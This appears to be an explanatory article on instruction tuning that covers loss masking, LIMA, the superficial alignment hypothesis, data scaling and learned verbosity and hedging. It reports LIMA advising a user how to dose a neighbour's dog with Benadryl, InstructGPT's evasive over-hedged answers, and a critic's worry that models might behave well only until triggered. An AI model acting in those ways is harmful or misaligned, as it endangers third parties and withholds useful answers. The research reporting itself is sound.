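# Data quality, data quantity and learned wordiness in instruction tuning

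## Supervised fine-tuning and the two questions asked about its data

Instruction tuning turns a language model that predicts text into an assistant that follows requests. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. They then train it on a far smaller collection of prompts, each paired with an answer they would like the model to give, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Researchers disagree about how large this collection needs to be, what makes it good, and what happens when another model writes the answers.

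### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues text, and in a quiz or exam paper, the text after a question is often another question. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) attributes base models' tendency to respond to questions with more questions to such lists in the training data. Fortune (2022) reported that a user who asked GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get a series of similar requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for, and it wrote four multiple-choice options. They chose that prompt to illustrate the behavior, and GPT-3 answered the question about half the time. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking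 Spell on Base LLMs*, list the usual outcomes: the model repeats the question, invents more questions, adds background, or answers in a form of little use to the person asking.

So a pretrained model may well have the knowledge to answer without the habit of answering. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes tuning as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because the tuning took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. Lin and colleagues tried to measure how much tuning changes a model. They took answers from a tuned model, Llama-2-chat, and checked which token the untuned Llama-2 ranked highest at each position, given the same preceding text. Over 1,000 prompts, the two models agreed at 77.7% of positions, and at 92.2% the tuned model's choice was among the base model's top three. The tokens that shifted were mostly stylistic,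 such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of disclaimers. Llama-2-chat had also been trained further after SFT, but models with SFT alone showed few shifted tokens too. The measure favors the base model, because at every position it is given the tuned model's answer up to that point, and a single shifted token at the beginning can decide whether the model answers at all.

### The loss, and why it leaves out the prompt

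SFT keeps the task of predicting the next token and changes the text. The developer writes each example as one sequence: a marker that opens the user's turn, the prompt, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the answer, and an end-of-turn token, the symbol a model emits to stop. Let $x$ be the prompt and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ the tokens of the answer, with the end-of-turn token last. The loss for one example, as Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, write it, is

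$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(c_j \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1})$$

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the answer has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and the end-of-turn token. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, its chance of writing exactly this answer is 0.01, and the loss is $-\ln 0.01$, about 4.6. If training raises all three probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.3.

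The training loss has no term for truth or usefulness. A false answer is counted in the same way as a true one, and each token of "Great question!" has as much weight as "Paris". The loss also includes the end-of-turn token, which teaches the model when to stop.

The prompt tokens are missing from the sum because the training code usually sets their loss to zero, a step known as masking. The model still reads the prompt, and every probability in the formula depends on it, but the model isn't trained to write prompts. The usual reasons, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), are that the developer wants a model that answers users rather than imitates them, and that a loss on prompts wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise them. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), on an Arabic-centred model, adds that masking avoids penalising short responses. Prompts can make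 up most of a dataset's text, and in Less MMLU Chat, one of the datasets Shi and colleagues used, they make up 96%.

It is less clear whether masking gives the best model. Shi and colleagues found that also training on the prompts often helped, especially when prompts were long and answers short, or when there were few training examples. They attributed this to less overfitting to the answers. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models with different weights on prompt and answer tokens. The conventional setting was not the best on average for any of their 15 pairings of model and dataset, and the best setting beat it by a mean of 6.55%.

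That comparison favors the alternatives, since it sets the best of 35 weightings against one fixed weighting on the same benchmarks. If the 35 were equally good and only noise separated them, the conventional one would still miss first place in all 15 pairings about 65% of the time. Six pairings gained more than 10%, which is hard to attribute to noise, but most of the others gained less than 3%. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) has a cleaner comparison between two runs that differ only in masking. The run without masking scored 39.4 and the run with it scored 38.7, but one pair of runs is weak evidence. Masking seems to be a reasonable default, though nobody has shown that it is optimal.

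### Where the examples come from

People write some of the examples. For InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and built an SFT set of about 13,000 prompts. A typical prompt is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, and the contractor writes the five ideas.

Researchers also convert existing datasets for testing language processing into training examples. For a film review labelled "positive", they put the question "Is this review positive or negative?" before the review and use the single word "Positive" as the answer. This is a cheap way to get hundreds of thousands of examples.

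The remaining source is other models. The model that writes the answers is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student. The examples are called synthetic data. Alpaca, a widely used synthetic dataset, has 52,002 examples from an OpenAI model. *CASTILLO* (2025) reproduces one in which the instruction is to explain why a fraction equals 1/4, the input is 4/16, and the answer begins by restating that 4/16 is equivalent to 1/4.

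The sources differ a good deal in shape. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, give average lengths, apparently in tokens:

| Dataset | Who or what wrote the answers | Examples | Prompt length | Answer length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan V2 (sample) | Converted datasets | 100,000 | 355.7 | 31.2 |
| Dolly | People | 15,011 | 118.1 | 91.3 |
| Open Assistant 1 | People | 34,795 | 34.8 | 212.5 |
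| Alpaca | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | 52,002 | 27.8 | 64.6 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 52,002 | 28.0 | 161.8 |
| ShareGPT | Various chat models | 168,864 | 71.0 | 357.8 |

Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca have the same number of examples and almost the same prompt length, but the answers in GPT4-Alpaca, which GPT-4 wrote, are two and a half times as long. Knowing only that a dataset is synthetic therefore doesn't help much in predicting what a student model will copy from it.

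Preference tuning comes after SFT. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In SFT the model sees one answer to imitate, with no worse answer to compare it with. Preference tuning supplies that comparison, and also teaches the model whatever the judges happen to like. Most assistants in use have had both kinds of training, so a habit found in one of them could come from either.

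### What "quality" and "quantity" can mean

Researchers use "quality" to mean any of several properties, often more than one at once. Correctness, difficulty and fit to the prompt are properties of single examples. A correct answer can still fit its prompt badly, as when someone asks for one line and gets five accurate paragraphs. Consistent style and variety can only be judged across the whole set. A thousand flawless recipes, for instance, are a poor training set for a general assistant because they lack variety.

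The two questions can have different answers in practice. *s1* (2025) describes a set of 1,000 hard questions with worked reasoning, used to tune a model to reason at length. The selection procedure first takes some questions from particular benchmarks, then repeatedly draws a subject at random and favours questions with long reasoning. This step makes the set varied and probably difficult, but it does not require the answers to be correct.

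Fit can also mean how well the data matches what users will ask. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on two collections of converted datasets, using about a million examples from each. Both models did slightly worse on prompts from the company's customers than the one tuned on the 13,000 contractor-written examples. The researchers attributed this to the tasks, since classification and question answering dominate such collections but made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. The result mostly shows that a large number of examples doesn't make up for having the wrong tasks, rather than that data quality matters more than quantity.

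"Quantity" is also ambiguous. It can mean unique examples, tokens, or training steps, where a step is one update of the model on a small batch. The *s1* set has only 1,000 examples but 4.7 million tokens, about as many as all 52,002 Alpaca examples together. Its developers trained on it for five passes in batches of 16, or 315 steps. One pass through Alpaca at the same batch size would take more than 3,200 steps. Reported lengths can also differ for the same dataset. Wang and colleagues give the average Alpaca answer length as 64.6, while Shi and colleagues give 45.2, probably because the latter counted words rather than tokens. For a set of programming answers, the figures are 67.8 and 27.4. This wider gap fits that explanation, because code breaks into many short tokens.

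This alone is enough to make two studies disagree. Shi and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama-2-7B, on Less MMLU Chat and on LIMA, the set of about 1,000 examples that Zhou, Liu and colleagues curated for *LIMA* (2023). Less MMLU Chat has 13,533 examples, with answers averaging 8 words. Their copy of LIMA has 1,030 examples, with answers averaging 443 words. They then used GPT-4 as an LLM judge, a model that grades or compares answers, to compare each trained model with Davinci-003. With the usual masked loss, the win rate, or the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model, was 33% for the LIMA model and 4% for the Less MMLU Chat model.

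The winning set had a thirteenth as many examples as Less MMLU Chat but four times as much answer text, which is the text the loss was computed on (roughly 456,000 words against 112,000). If prompts are included, Less MMLU Chat is larger by a factor of six. None of these comparisons shows that the amount of data caused the result, because the two sets also differ in subject, style and answer length.

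### Verbosity and hedging

Take the question "Can I freeze cooked rice?" Here is an answer in 12 words:

> Yes. Cool it quickly, freeze it within a day, and reheat thoroughly.

And one in 120:

> Great question! Freezing cooked rice is something many people wonder about, and the answer can depend on several factors. In general, cooked rice may be frozen, although results could vary with the type of rice and your freezer. To freeze it, let the rice cool quickly, place it in an airtight container, and put it in the freezer within a day. When you are ready to eat it, reheat it thoroughly. Rice left at room temperature for hours can make you ill, and reheating may not make it safe. It is important to note that everyone's circumstances are different, so consider consulting a food safety professional. In summary, freezing cooked rice can be a very convenient option when done properly.

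Verbosity is length that adds nothing the reader needs, so a word count alone can't measure it. Most of the extra 108 words are verbose in this sense, but the detail about the container is useful, and the sentence about room temperature could prevent an illness.

A hedge is wording that weakens a claim or adds a caveat. The long answer has several. "The answer can depend on several factors" would fit almost any question. "Reheating may not make it safe" is also a hedge, but removing "may" would make it less accurate, because some batches of badly stored rice will make people ill after reheating and others won't.

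A hedge is uninformative if a model uses it about as often when it is right as when it is wrong. If a model's answers are right 80% of the time both with and without "it depends", the phrase doesn't help the reader judge which answers to trust. Ouyang and colleagues give an example from InstructGPT. When they asked what happens if one fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this, listed factors, and only at the end said that the pumpkin might be obliterated. They suspected that their own instructions were partly to blame, since they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. That would make preference tuning part of the cause, but it doesn't show what happens when a student model then copies such answers through SFT.

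### The two questions

One question about SFT data is whether a developer gains more by adding examples or by improving the existing ones. Another is why training on chat models' answers so often makes the student model's own answers long-winded and full of qualifications. These questions are hard to separate because, if judges favour long answers, a dataset of long answers will seem high-quality even if it isn't.

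The evidence comes from several kinds of study. In preference comparisons, people or an LLM judge choose between two models' answers. In scaling experiments, researchers add training examples and measure skill. In selection experiments, they compare a model trained on part of a pool of examples with one trained on the whole pool. Developers also report how much data they used for released models. To study style transfer, researchers vary how the training answers are written and check whether the trained model's answers change in the same way. Others measure length and hedging in deployed assistants' answers, usually without knowing what data the assistants were trained on.

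## Small hand-picked sets compared with large ones by preference

The best-known argument for small datasets comes from LIMA, a model that Zhou and colleagues made in 2023 by tuning Meta's LLaMa 65B on 1,000 examples. They used SFT without preference tuning, and had people compare LIMA's answers with those of five other assistants, including GPT-4. These models are all long out of date, so the rankings are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still cite LIMA as evidence that a thousand good examples are enough. The experiment supports that claim less firmly than its headline figures suggest.

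### The 1,000 examples

Three quarters of the examples came from websites. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. Lengths here are in tokens:

| Source | Examples | Average prompt length | Average answer length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
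| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 40 | 334 |

These averages imply about 685,000 tokens of answers, more than half of them from wikiHow, a site of how-to articles. The average answer is roughly ten times as long as one in Alpaca.

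Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. Zhou and colleagues spread their sample across its subjects, took the highest-scoring questions, and kept the top answer to each if its score was at least 10. They then removed answers shorter than 1,200 characters (about 200 words) or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that mention other answers. Only the score filter has much to do with whether an answer is right. The others select for length and style, and the minimum length excludes even good answers if they are short.

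The researchers drew a category from wikiHow, then an article within it, and used the article's title as the prompt. They picked the Reddit stories and poems by hand because popular Reddit posts are often jokes. They wrote some answers themselves, keeping to one tone and often acknowledging the question first, which had improved the model in early experiments. They wanted varied prompts, with all the answers in the consistent style of a helpful assistant.

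Training ran for 15 passes through LIMA in batches of 32, or about 470 steps. The researchers chose the version to test by hand from between the fifth and tenth pass, using 50 further prompts, because the usual automatic measure was misleading. As training went on, the model got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, while ChatGPT gave the model's own answers higher grades. LIMA has about a fiftieth as many examples as Alpaca, but in five to ten passes the model trained on roughly 3.4 to 6.9 million answer tokens, compared with about 3.4 million in a single pass through Alpaca.

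### Wins, losses and ties

The test used 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 that some of the researchers had written. Each model answered each prompt once. Crowd workers then saw LIMA's answer beside a rival's and marked one as better, or neither as significantly better. The headline figures add the ties to LIMA's wins, and on that count LIMA did as well as GPT-4 or better on 43% of prompts. *MetaAI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong with the subtitle "less is less for alignment", gives the wins and losses separately. The ties are the remainder:

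| Rival | LIMA preferred | Neither | Rival preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| Davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

LIMA was rated equal to or better than GPT-4 in 43% of cases, but better in only 18% and worse in 57%. The critic estimated that LIMA would win 29% of the time if raters had to choose, assuming that strength of preference follows a bell curve. Dropping the ties gives 24%. The results against Davinci-003 and Bard are inconclusive, because with 300 prompts a nine-point gap in either direction could plausibly be chance.

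LIMA's comparison with Alpaca is more informative than its comparisons with GPT-4, Claude or Bard, because Zhou and colleagues trained this version of Alpaca from the same base model as LIMA, LLaMa 65B. Raters preferred LIMA twice as often as Alpaca. GPT-4, Claude and Bard have different base models, so a win or loss against them is not good evidence about LIMA's 1,000 examples.

The LIMA and Alpaca sets differ in many ways. People wrote most of LIMA's answers, while an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's, and LIMA's are far longer. Raters may have preferred the model trained on LIMA because its answers were more accurate, or because they were longer and more detailed. The researchers didn't report how long either model's answers were. They got similar results when they repeated the comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 78% of the time, and the raters agreed with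 one another 82% of the time. The preference is therefore probably not noise, but people and GPT-4 could easily both prefer long answers. Later experiments test the effect of length more directly by training models on only the longest answers in a pool.

### The experiments on a smaller model

To find out why so few examples were enough, Zhou and colleagues tuned the 7B version of LLaMa on several other sets and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. To test the effect of quality, they compared 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 unfiltered ones, and the model tuned on the filtered set scored about 0.5 points higher. For variety, they compared the filtered Stack Exchange set with 2,000 wikiHow examples, whose prompts are all "how to" questions, and the Stack Exchange set led to a higher score. For quantity, they used increasingly large samples of filtered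 Stack Exchange data, and the score stayed flat over a 16-fold increase.

The grading instructions make the half-point gain hard to interpret. Only answers that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists can get a 6. A clear and complete answer that lacks detail gets a 3, and a detailed answer gets a 4 even if some of its points are repetitive. The unfiltered set contains answers under 1,200 characters and the filtered set has none, so the model trained on unfiltered data probably wrote shorter answers, which score lower under these instructions. The researchers didn't test the vote threshold and the length limits separately, so the gain could come from better answers, longer ones, or both.

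Length can't fully explain the scores. The wikiHow answers are by far the longest and have plenty of headings, yet the model trained on them did worse than the one trained on Stack Exchange. The researchers attribute this to the lack of variety in the wikiHow prompts, but concede that the two sites differ in other ways. Another possible reason is that training cut texts off at 2,048 tokens. The wikiHow answers averaged 1,811 tokens, so many probably lost their endings, including the end-of-turn token.

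The plateau comes from one source of data, one small model and one LLM judge. Training on more Stack Exchange answers didn't raise ChatGPT's ratings of the model's helpfulness, but the model could still have been learning, because ChatGPT had no answer key and the grading scale doesn't mention accuracy. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured scores on task benchmarks instead, and on many tasks these levelled off only after a good deal of tuning.

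### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues ran these experiments to test what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (here, both SFT and preference tuning) teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In other words, pretraining exposes the model to many ways of writing, and tuning teaches it to write like an assistant. If the hypothesis is right, they argue, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune the model.

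The preference results and the plateau are evidence about the corollary that a small set is enough. They provide little evidence about where the model's knowledge came from, because none of these tests measured what it knew before and after tuning. A small set might also seem to be enough only because raters can't see what a larger one would add.

A small experiment with dialogues is better evidence for the hypothesis itself. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contain no conversations, and it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges in 6 of 10 live conversations. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, 10 of their own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and retrained from the base model. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% (19 of 42) to 76.1% (35 of 46), and failures fell from 15 to 1. Thirty dialogues can hardly have taught the model to converse, so it must already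 have had most of the ability. In a similar test, six examples with unusual formatting requirements were enough for LIMA to write a structured marketing plan, though the set contained no marketing plans.

The sample is small, and the researchers held and graded the conversations themselves, but the improvement is large. The result also shows that 1,000 carefully chosen examples can leave a model with a serious weakness if none of them is of the right kind.

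### Benchmarks

The LessWrong critic's broader complaint was that the researchers relied on preference judgments and ran no standard benchmarks. People comparing two fluent answers can easily miss an error. One of LIMA's published sample answers, about a time traveller at the 1969 Moon landing, mentions Neil Armstrong's famous first step and then describes Buzz Aldrin stepping out before Armstrong.

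The critic also argued that developers use preference tuning mainly to make harmful or false answers rare, and that an average over ordinary prompts hardly measures this. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but the researchers didn't report how safely its rivals answered them. In one failure, a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, and LIMA recommended Benadryl and explained how to give it. The critic doubted that SFT could ever fix this, since a small set of good answers is also consistent with a model that behaves well only until something triggers bad behaviour. A commenter pointed out that the hypothesis doesn't imply that tuning will rule out bad answers.

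Other commenters replied that human judgement is better than many benchmarks, whose questions can leak into training data, and that GPT-4 was very hard to beat. The best reply was that the critic had asked for the wrong tests. MMLU and HellaSwag, two of the benchmarks *MetaAI* lists, measure knowledge and common sense, which this kind of tuning rarely improves. If the hypothesis is right, LIMA should score close to the base model on them, and a modest score wouldn't count against it. But this also makes such benchmarks a natural test of the hypothesis, so leaving them out was still a mistake.

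Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, ran the missing tests on two other models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B. They tuned each on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on a large set of more than 56,000 examples with mostly short answers. On 34 benchmarks, the LIMA-tuned models beat the base models but did worse than those tuned on the large sets, especially in reading comprehension at 30B. On LIMA's 300 test prompts, however, GPT-4 as judge preferred the LIMA-tuned 30B model to the one tuned on the large set 60.7% of the time. The researchers noticed that the LIMA-tuned models' answers were wordier and more often in bullet points, but they didn't measure length.

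The large sets did better on the benchmarks because they included examples that resembled the benchmark questions. The 7B model did as well with a random 5,000 examples from one large set as with the whole set, and the 30B model did as well with a random 1,000 from the other. Jha and colleagues conclude that performance is determined by the composition of the data, not its size.

Their preference results fit this less well. The 30B model tuned on the random 1,000 examples beat the LIMA-tuned model in only 20.5% of comparisons, while the one tuned on all 56,200 won 39.3%. Adding more of the same data nearly doubled the win rate without changing the benchmark scores. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the increase is at least a reason not to treat LIMA's plateau as a general rule. Mixing LIMA with the random examples worked well on both kinds of test. At 7B, GPT-4 preferred the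 mixture to LIMA alone 65.1% of the time.

### Which tokens tuning changes

Lin and colleagues compared tuned and base models token by token, a method that needs no judge, and found that tuning shifts few tokens and mostly stylistic ones. In each of three pairs of 7B models, 5% to 7% of the tuned model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three. The differences were concentrated at the start of the answer, and after about five tokens the tuned model's choice was, on average, among the base model's top five. In one example, the base model ranks the answer's key word, "Chihuahua", first at that position, and it can write the answer by itself if given the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

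This is direct evidence that the base model already has much of the knowledge in a tuned model's answers. It is weaker evidence that tuning is superficial, because a few tokens can change the rest of an answer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a similar pattern after reinforcement learning on maths problems, which developers use to improve reasoning. The tuned model's predictions were almost the same as the base model's at more than 83% of positions with one method and more than 98% with another. If training for reasoning also leaves most predictions nearly unchanged, a low count of shifted tokens can't show that only style has changed.

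Style and content may also be hard to separate. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), researchers banned a single common word or punctuation mark from the answers of seven tuned models, which made the answers 14% to 48% less comprehensive. Suppressing an opener such as "Certainly!" caused a 40% loss in the most fragile model. Base models showed no consistent loss under the same bans. The tuned models seem to have learned to rely on particular wording to produce content, so a shifted token like "Certainly" may affect an answer's content as well as its style.

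If tuning mainly supplies a style, a good prompt should supply it too. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a method that gives base models a fixed prompt with general instructions and three example answers, 1,011 tokens in all. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers on six qualities from 1 to 5. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, against 4.44 for its official tuned version. Llama-2-70B also scored slightly higher with the prompt, at 4.74 against 4.67, but the weaker Llama-2-7B scored lower than its tuned version.

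The style of the examples in the prompt made a large difference. With plain examples, Llama-2-7B received an average grade of 3.18 and wrote 87 words per answer. With URIAL, whose examples open warmly, list their points and end with a summary, it averaged 4.33 and 200 words. A model can evidently pick up an assistant's manner from three examples, but here too grades rose with length.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. On the first turn, only Llama-2-70B and the first version of Mistral-7B beat their official tuned versions with URIAL, and both had been in the original experiment. Results were much worse on the second turn, where GPT-4's base model scored 5.04 with URIAL and the released GPT-4 scored 9.03.

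Zhao and colleagues also found that part of URIAL's success came from its text-generation settings, which always take the most likely token and penalize repetition. With those settings, a later version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first turns with no examples at all, and 7.00 with URIAL. This supports the claim that base models can already answer questions. But when prompting and tuning used the same high-quality examples, they performed about equally on the first turn, and tuning was clearly better on the second.

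### Making the hypothesis precise

Much of the disagreement arises because the hypothesis is vague about what counts as knowledge or format. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changes to its final output layer alone. Such changes were enough for safe and non-toxic answers, but left a gap on maths problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* calls the hypothesis wrong outright, because later training changes style and also raises scores on reasoning tests. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024), updating all of a model's weights degraded its knowledge, while LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, taught it little beyond how to begin an answer and which stylistic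 tokens to use.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the vague terms with a length. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of new weights. The hypothesis then becomes that, with a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper limit.

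Some of these limits are very low. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, none of the three pretrained models tested scored above 29.6% at the start. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. That is too little information to have taught the model arithmetic. The best scores on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, required a little over 1.25 megabytes. That is far more than a short prompt, though tiny compared with the terabytes of pretraining data.

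The definition fits the corollary about small datasets better than the claim about format, since a short program could supply a method of working as well as a style. It also helps explain the finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that scores can level off only after a lot of tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount of information a task needs depends on the target score. A few examples may produce most of the improvement, but a developer who wants the last few points may still need a large dataset.

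## Experiments that add examples and measure skill

To find out when a model stops learning from SFT, researchers tune the same base model on larger and larger samples of one dataset and test each version on questions with known answers. In most of these experiments, skill keeps rising well past LIMA's 1,000 examples, though more and more slowly and mainly on tasks that resemble the training data.

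### From 0 to 10,000 examples

Earlier researchers had fitted scaling curves to fine-tuning, but Raghavendra and colleagues seem to have been the first to test the superficial alignment hypothesis systematically in this way. They took base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families and tuned them separately for school maths, coding, following detailed instructions, and answering questions that require combining two facts. The training sets had 0, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples, except where the data ran out first, at 7,500 for maths and 2,700 for the two-fact questions. They trained each model for three passes through its set.

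They fitted the scores with the curve

$$P = aD^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the benchmark score, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model and task. This is a power law, so multiplying $D$ by ten always multiplies $P$ by the same factor. If $b$ is 5, the factor is $10^{1/5}$, or about 1.58. A model that scores 20% with 100 examples would score 32% with 1,000 and 50% with 10,000. The first 900 extra examples add 12 points, and the next 9,000 add only another 18.

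The fit cannot hold at either extreme. With no examples, it predicts a score of zero, but base models can solve some problems without any tuning. It also predicts that the model in this example would score 80% with 100,000 examples and 126% with a million. With only about six dataset sizes per task, it is also hard to distinguish this curve from a logarithmic one, where each tenfold increase in examples adds the same number of points.

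A $b$ of 5 is close to the steepest case that Raghavendra and colleagues found. Their fitted values imply these factors for ten times the data:

| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.52 |
| SubQA (two-fact questions) | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| StarCoder Self-Align (coding) | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.38 |
| Conifer (instructions) | 1.21 | 1.28 | 1.26 |
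| Dolly (instructions) | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 |

The researchers trained three models on Conifer and on Dolly and tested them on the same benchmark, IFEval. All three gained more from extra Conifer examples. The researchers conclude that better data scales better, but here the "better" data is mostly data that more closely resembles the test. Conifer's prompts list several constraints that the answer must meet, as IFEval's do, while a typical Dolly prompt is "How do I start running?" Small differences in the table mean little, because the fits are rough. When the researchers repeated the fit for Llama-3-8B on Conifer to compare model sizes, $b$ was 13.5 instead of 11.9.

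Training on the larger sets also took more steps. With the researchers' batch sizes, three passes through 100 examples took 150 steps, while three passes through 7,500 took about 1,400. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the extra steps rather than the extra examples.

### Format comes early and reasoning later

Raghavendra and colleagues also examined what models learned from the later examples. The training answers for maths and two-fact questions follow a fixed pattern of sub-questions leading to a final answer. The researchers collected the wrong answers that Llama-3 models gave at several stages and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check each one for format and reasoning errors. Format errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set.

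So a hundred examples were enough to teach the style, as the hypothesis predicts, but accuracy kept improving long after that. The researchers also report that the total number of mistakes tracks reasoning errors more closely than format errors, with an $r^2$ of 0.98 against 0.93 for maths. This is weak support because each figure comes from only four stages of training. It is also nearly true by definition, since a wrong answer in the right format almost has to contain a reasoning or arithmetic error.

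Their most telling result comes from two versions of Llama-3-8B with equal amounts of data. They tuned one on 1,000 LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 GSM8K examples, then gave both the GSM8K test:

| | LIMA-trained | GSM8K-trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |

On at least 32% of the questions, only the GSM8K-trained model was right, yet GPT-4o almost never preferred it. The researchers' explanation is that an LLM judge can favour a chatbot's manner over a correct but terse solution. On the two-fact questions, however, the task-trained model was more accurate (36% against 21%) and also won more comparisons (57% against 20%). Win rates can therefore agree with accuracy, but detecting that they didn't on the maths questions required an answer key.

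To test the hypothesis's claim about where knowledge comes from, Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. After SFT on the events, the base model correctly answered 37 of the 100 questions that combined an event with another fact. A version first tuned on older two-fact questions answered 55. When the researchers put the event in the prompt instead of training on it, the scores were 34 and 71. SFT can evidently add some facts, and earlier practice helps a model use them, although part of the benefit may come from practising the same form of question.

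### Larger sets and narrower gains

Ten thousand examples is a small set by current standards. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, extended the test to sets of 50,000 to 400,000 maths examples, with one pass through each. They used a billion-parameter model that they had pretrained themselves, so they knew exactly what was in its earlier training data. Its maths scores kept rising as the sets grew, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Its scores on code, logic, tables and common sense, which the SFT data didn't cover, fluctuated and sometimes fell.

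Performance also kept improving as examples were added in *SWE-Master* (2026), which is about agents that resolve software issues. The share of issues that the model resolved rose from 6.2% without tuning to 57.8% with 60,000 examples. The curve was roughly logarithmic and began to flatten after 48,000. More synthetic data does not have to make a model wordier, since over the same range the average attempt fell from about 115 turns to 94 and the model's reasoning from 14,800 tokens to 12,700.

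Skill can jump suddenly as examples are added. *PhysFieldBench* (2026) tests whether models that take images as input understand physical fields. A model trained on 450 examples scored 1.7. With 900 it scored 4.1, and with 2,250 it scored 45.9. No power law fits those numbers. Doubling the set to 4,500 examples added less than two points. If training on the larger sets also took more updates, as it usually does, the jump may have depended on the length of training as much as on the number of examples.

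With that last doubling, the score on the 18 kinds of task that the training data covered rose from 52.6 to 58.2, while the score on other tasks fell from 25.8 to 16.2. Qi and colleagues found the same pattern. How much data is enough therefore depends on the purpose of the model. Someone building a tool for the covered tasks should prefer the larger set, but someone building a general assistant might not.

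In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), models that reason about images stopped improving much earlier. SFT was most useful with 1,000 to 5,000 examples, and scores levelled off or fell slightly with 10,000 to 20,000. Reinforcement learning kept improving scores over that range, but SFT on 2,000 examples did about as well as reinforcement learning on 20,000.

### New prompts, new answers and equal counts

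A developer can enlarge a dataset by collecting new prompts or by having the teacher answer the same prompts several times. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, did both. They built seven sets of maths and coding solutions, from 36,000 examples to 2.2 million, using the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. They then fitted average accuracy $z$ to the number of prompts $x$ and the number of answers per prompt $y$:

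$$z = a\log_2 x + b\log_2 y + c$$

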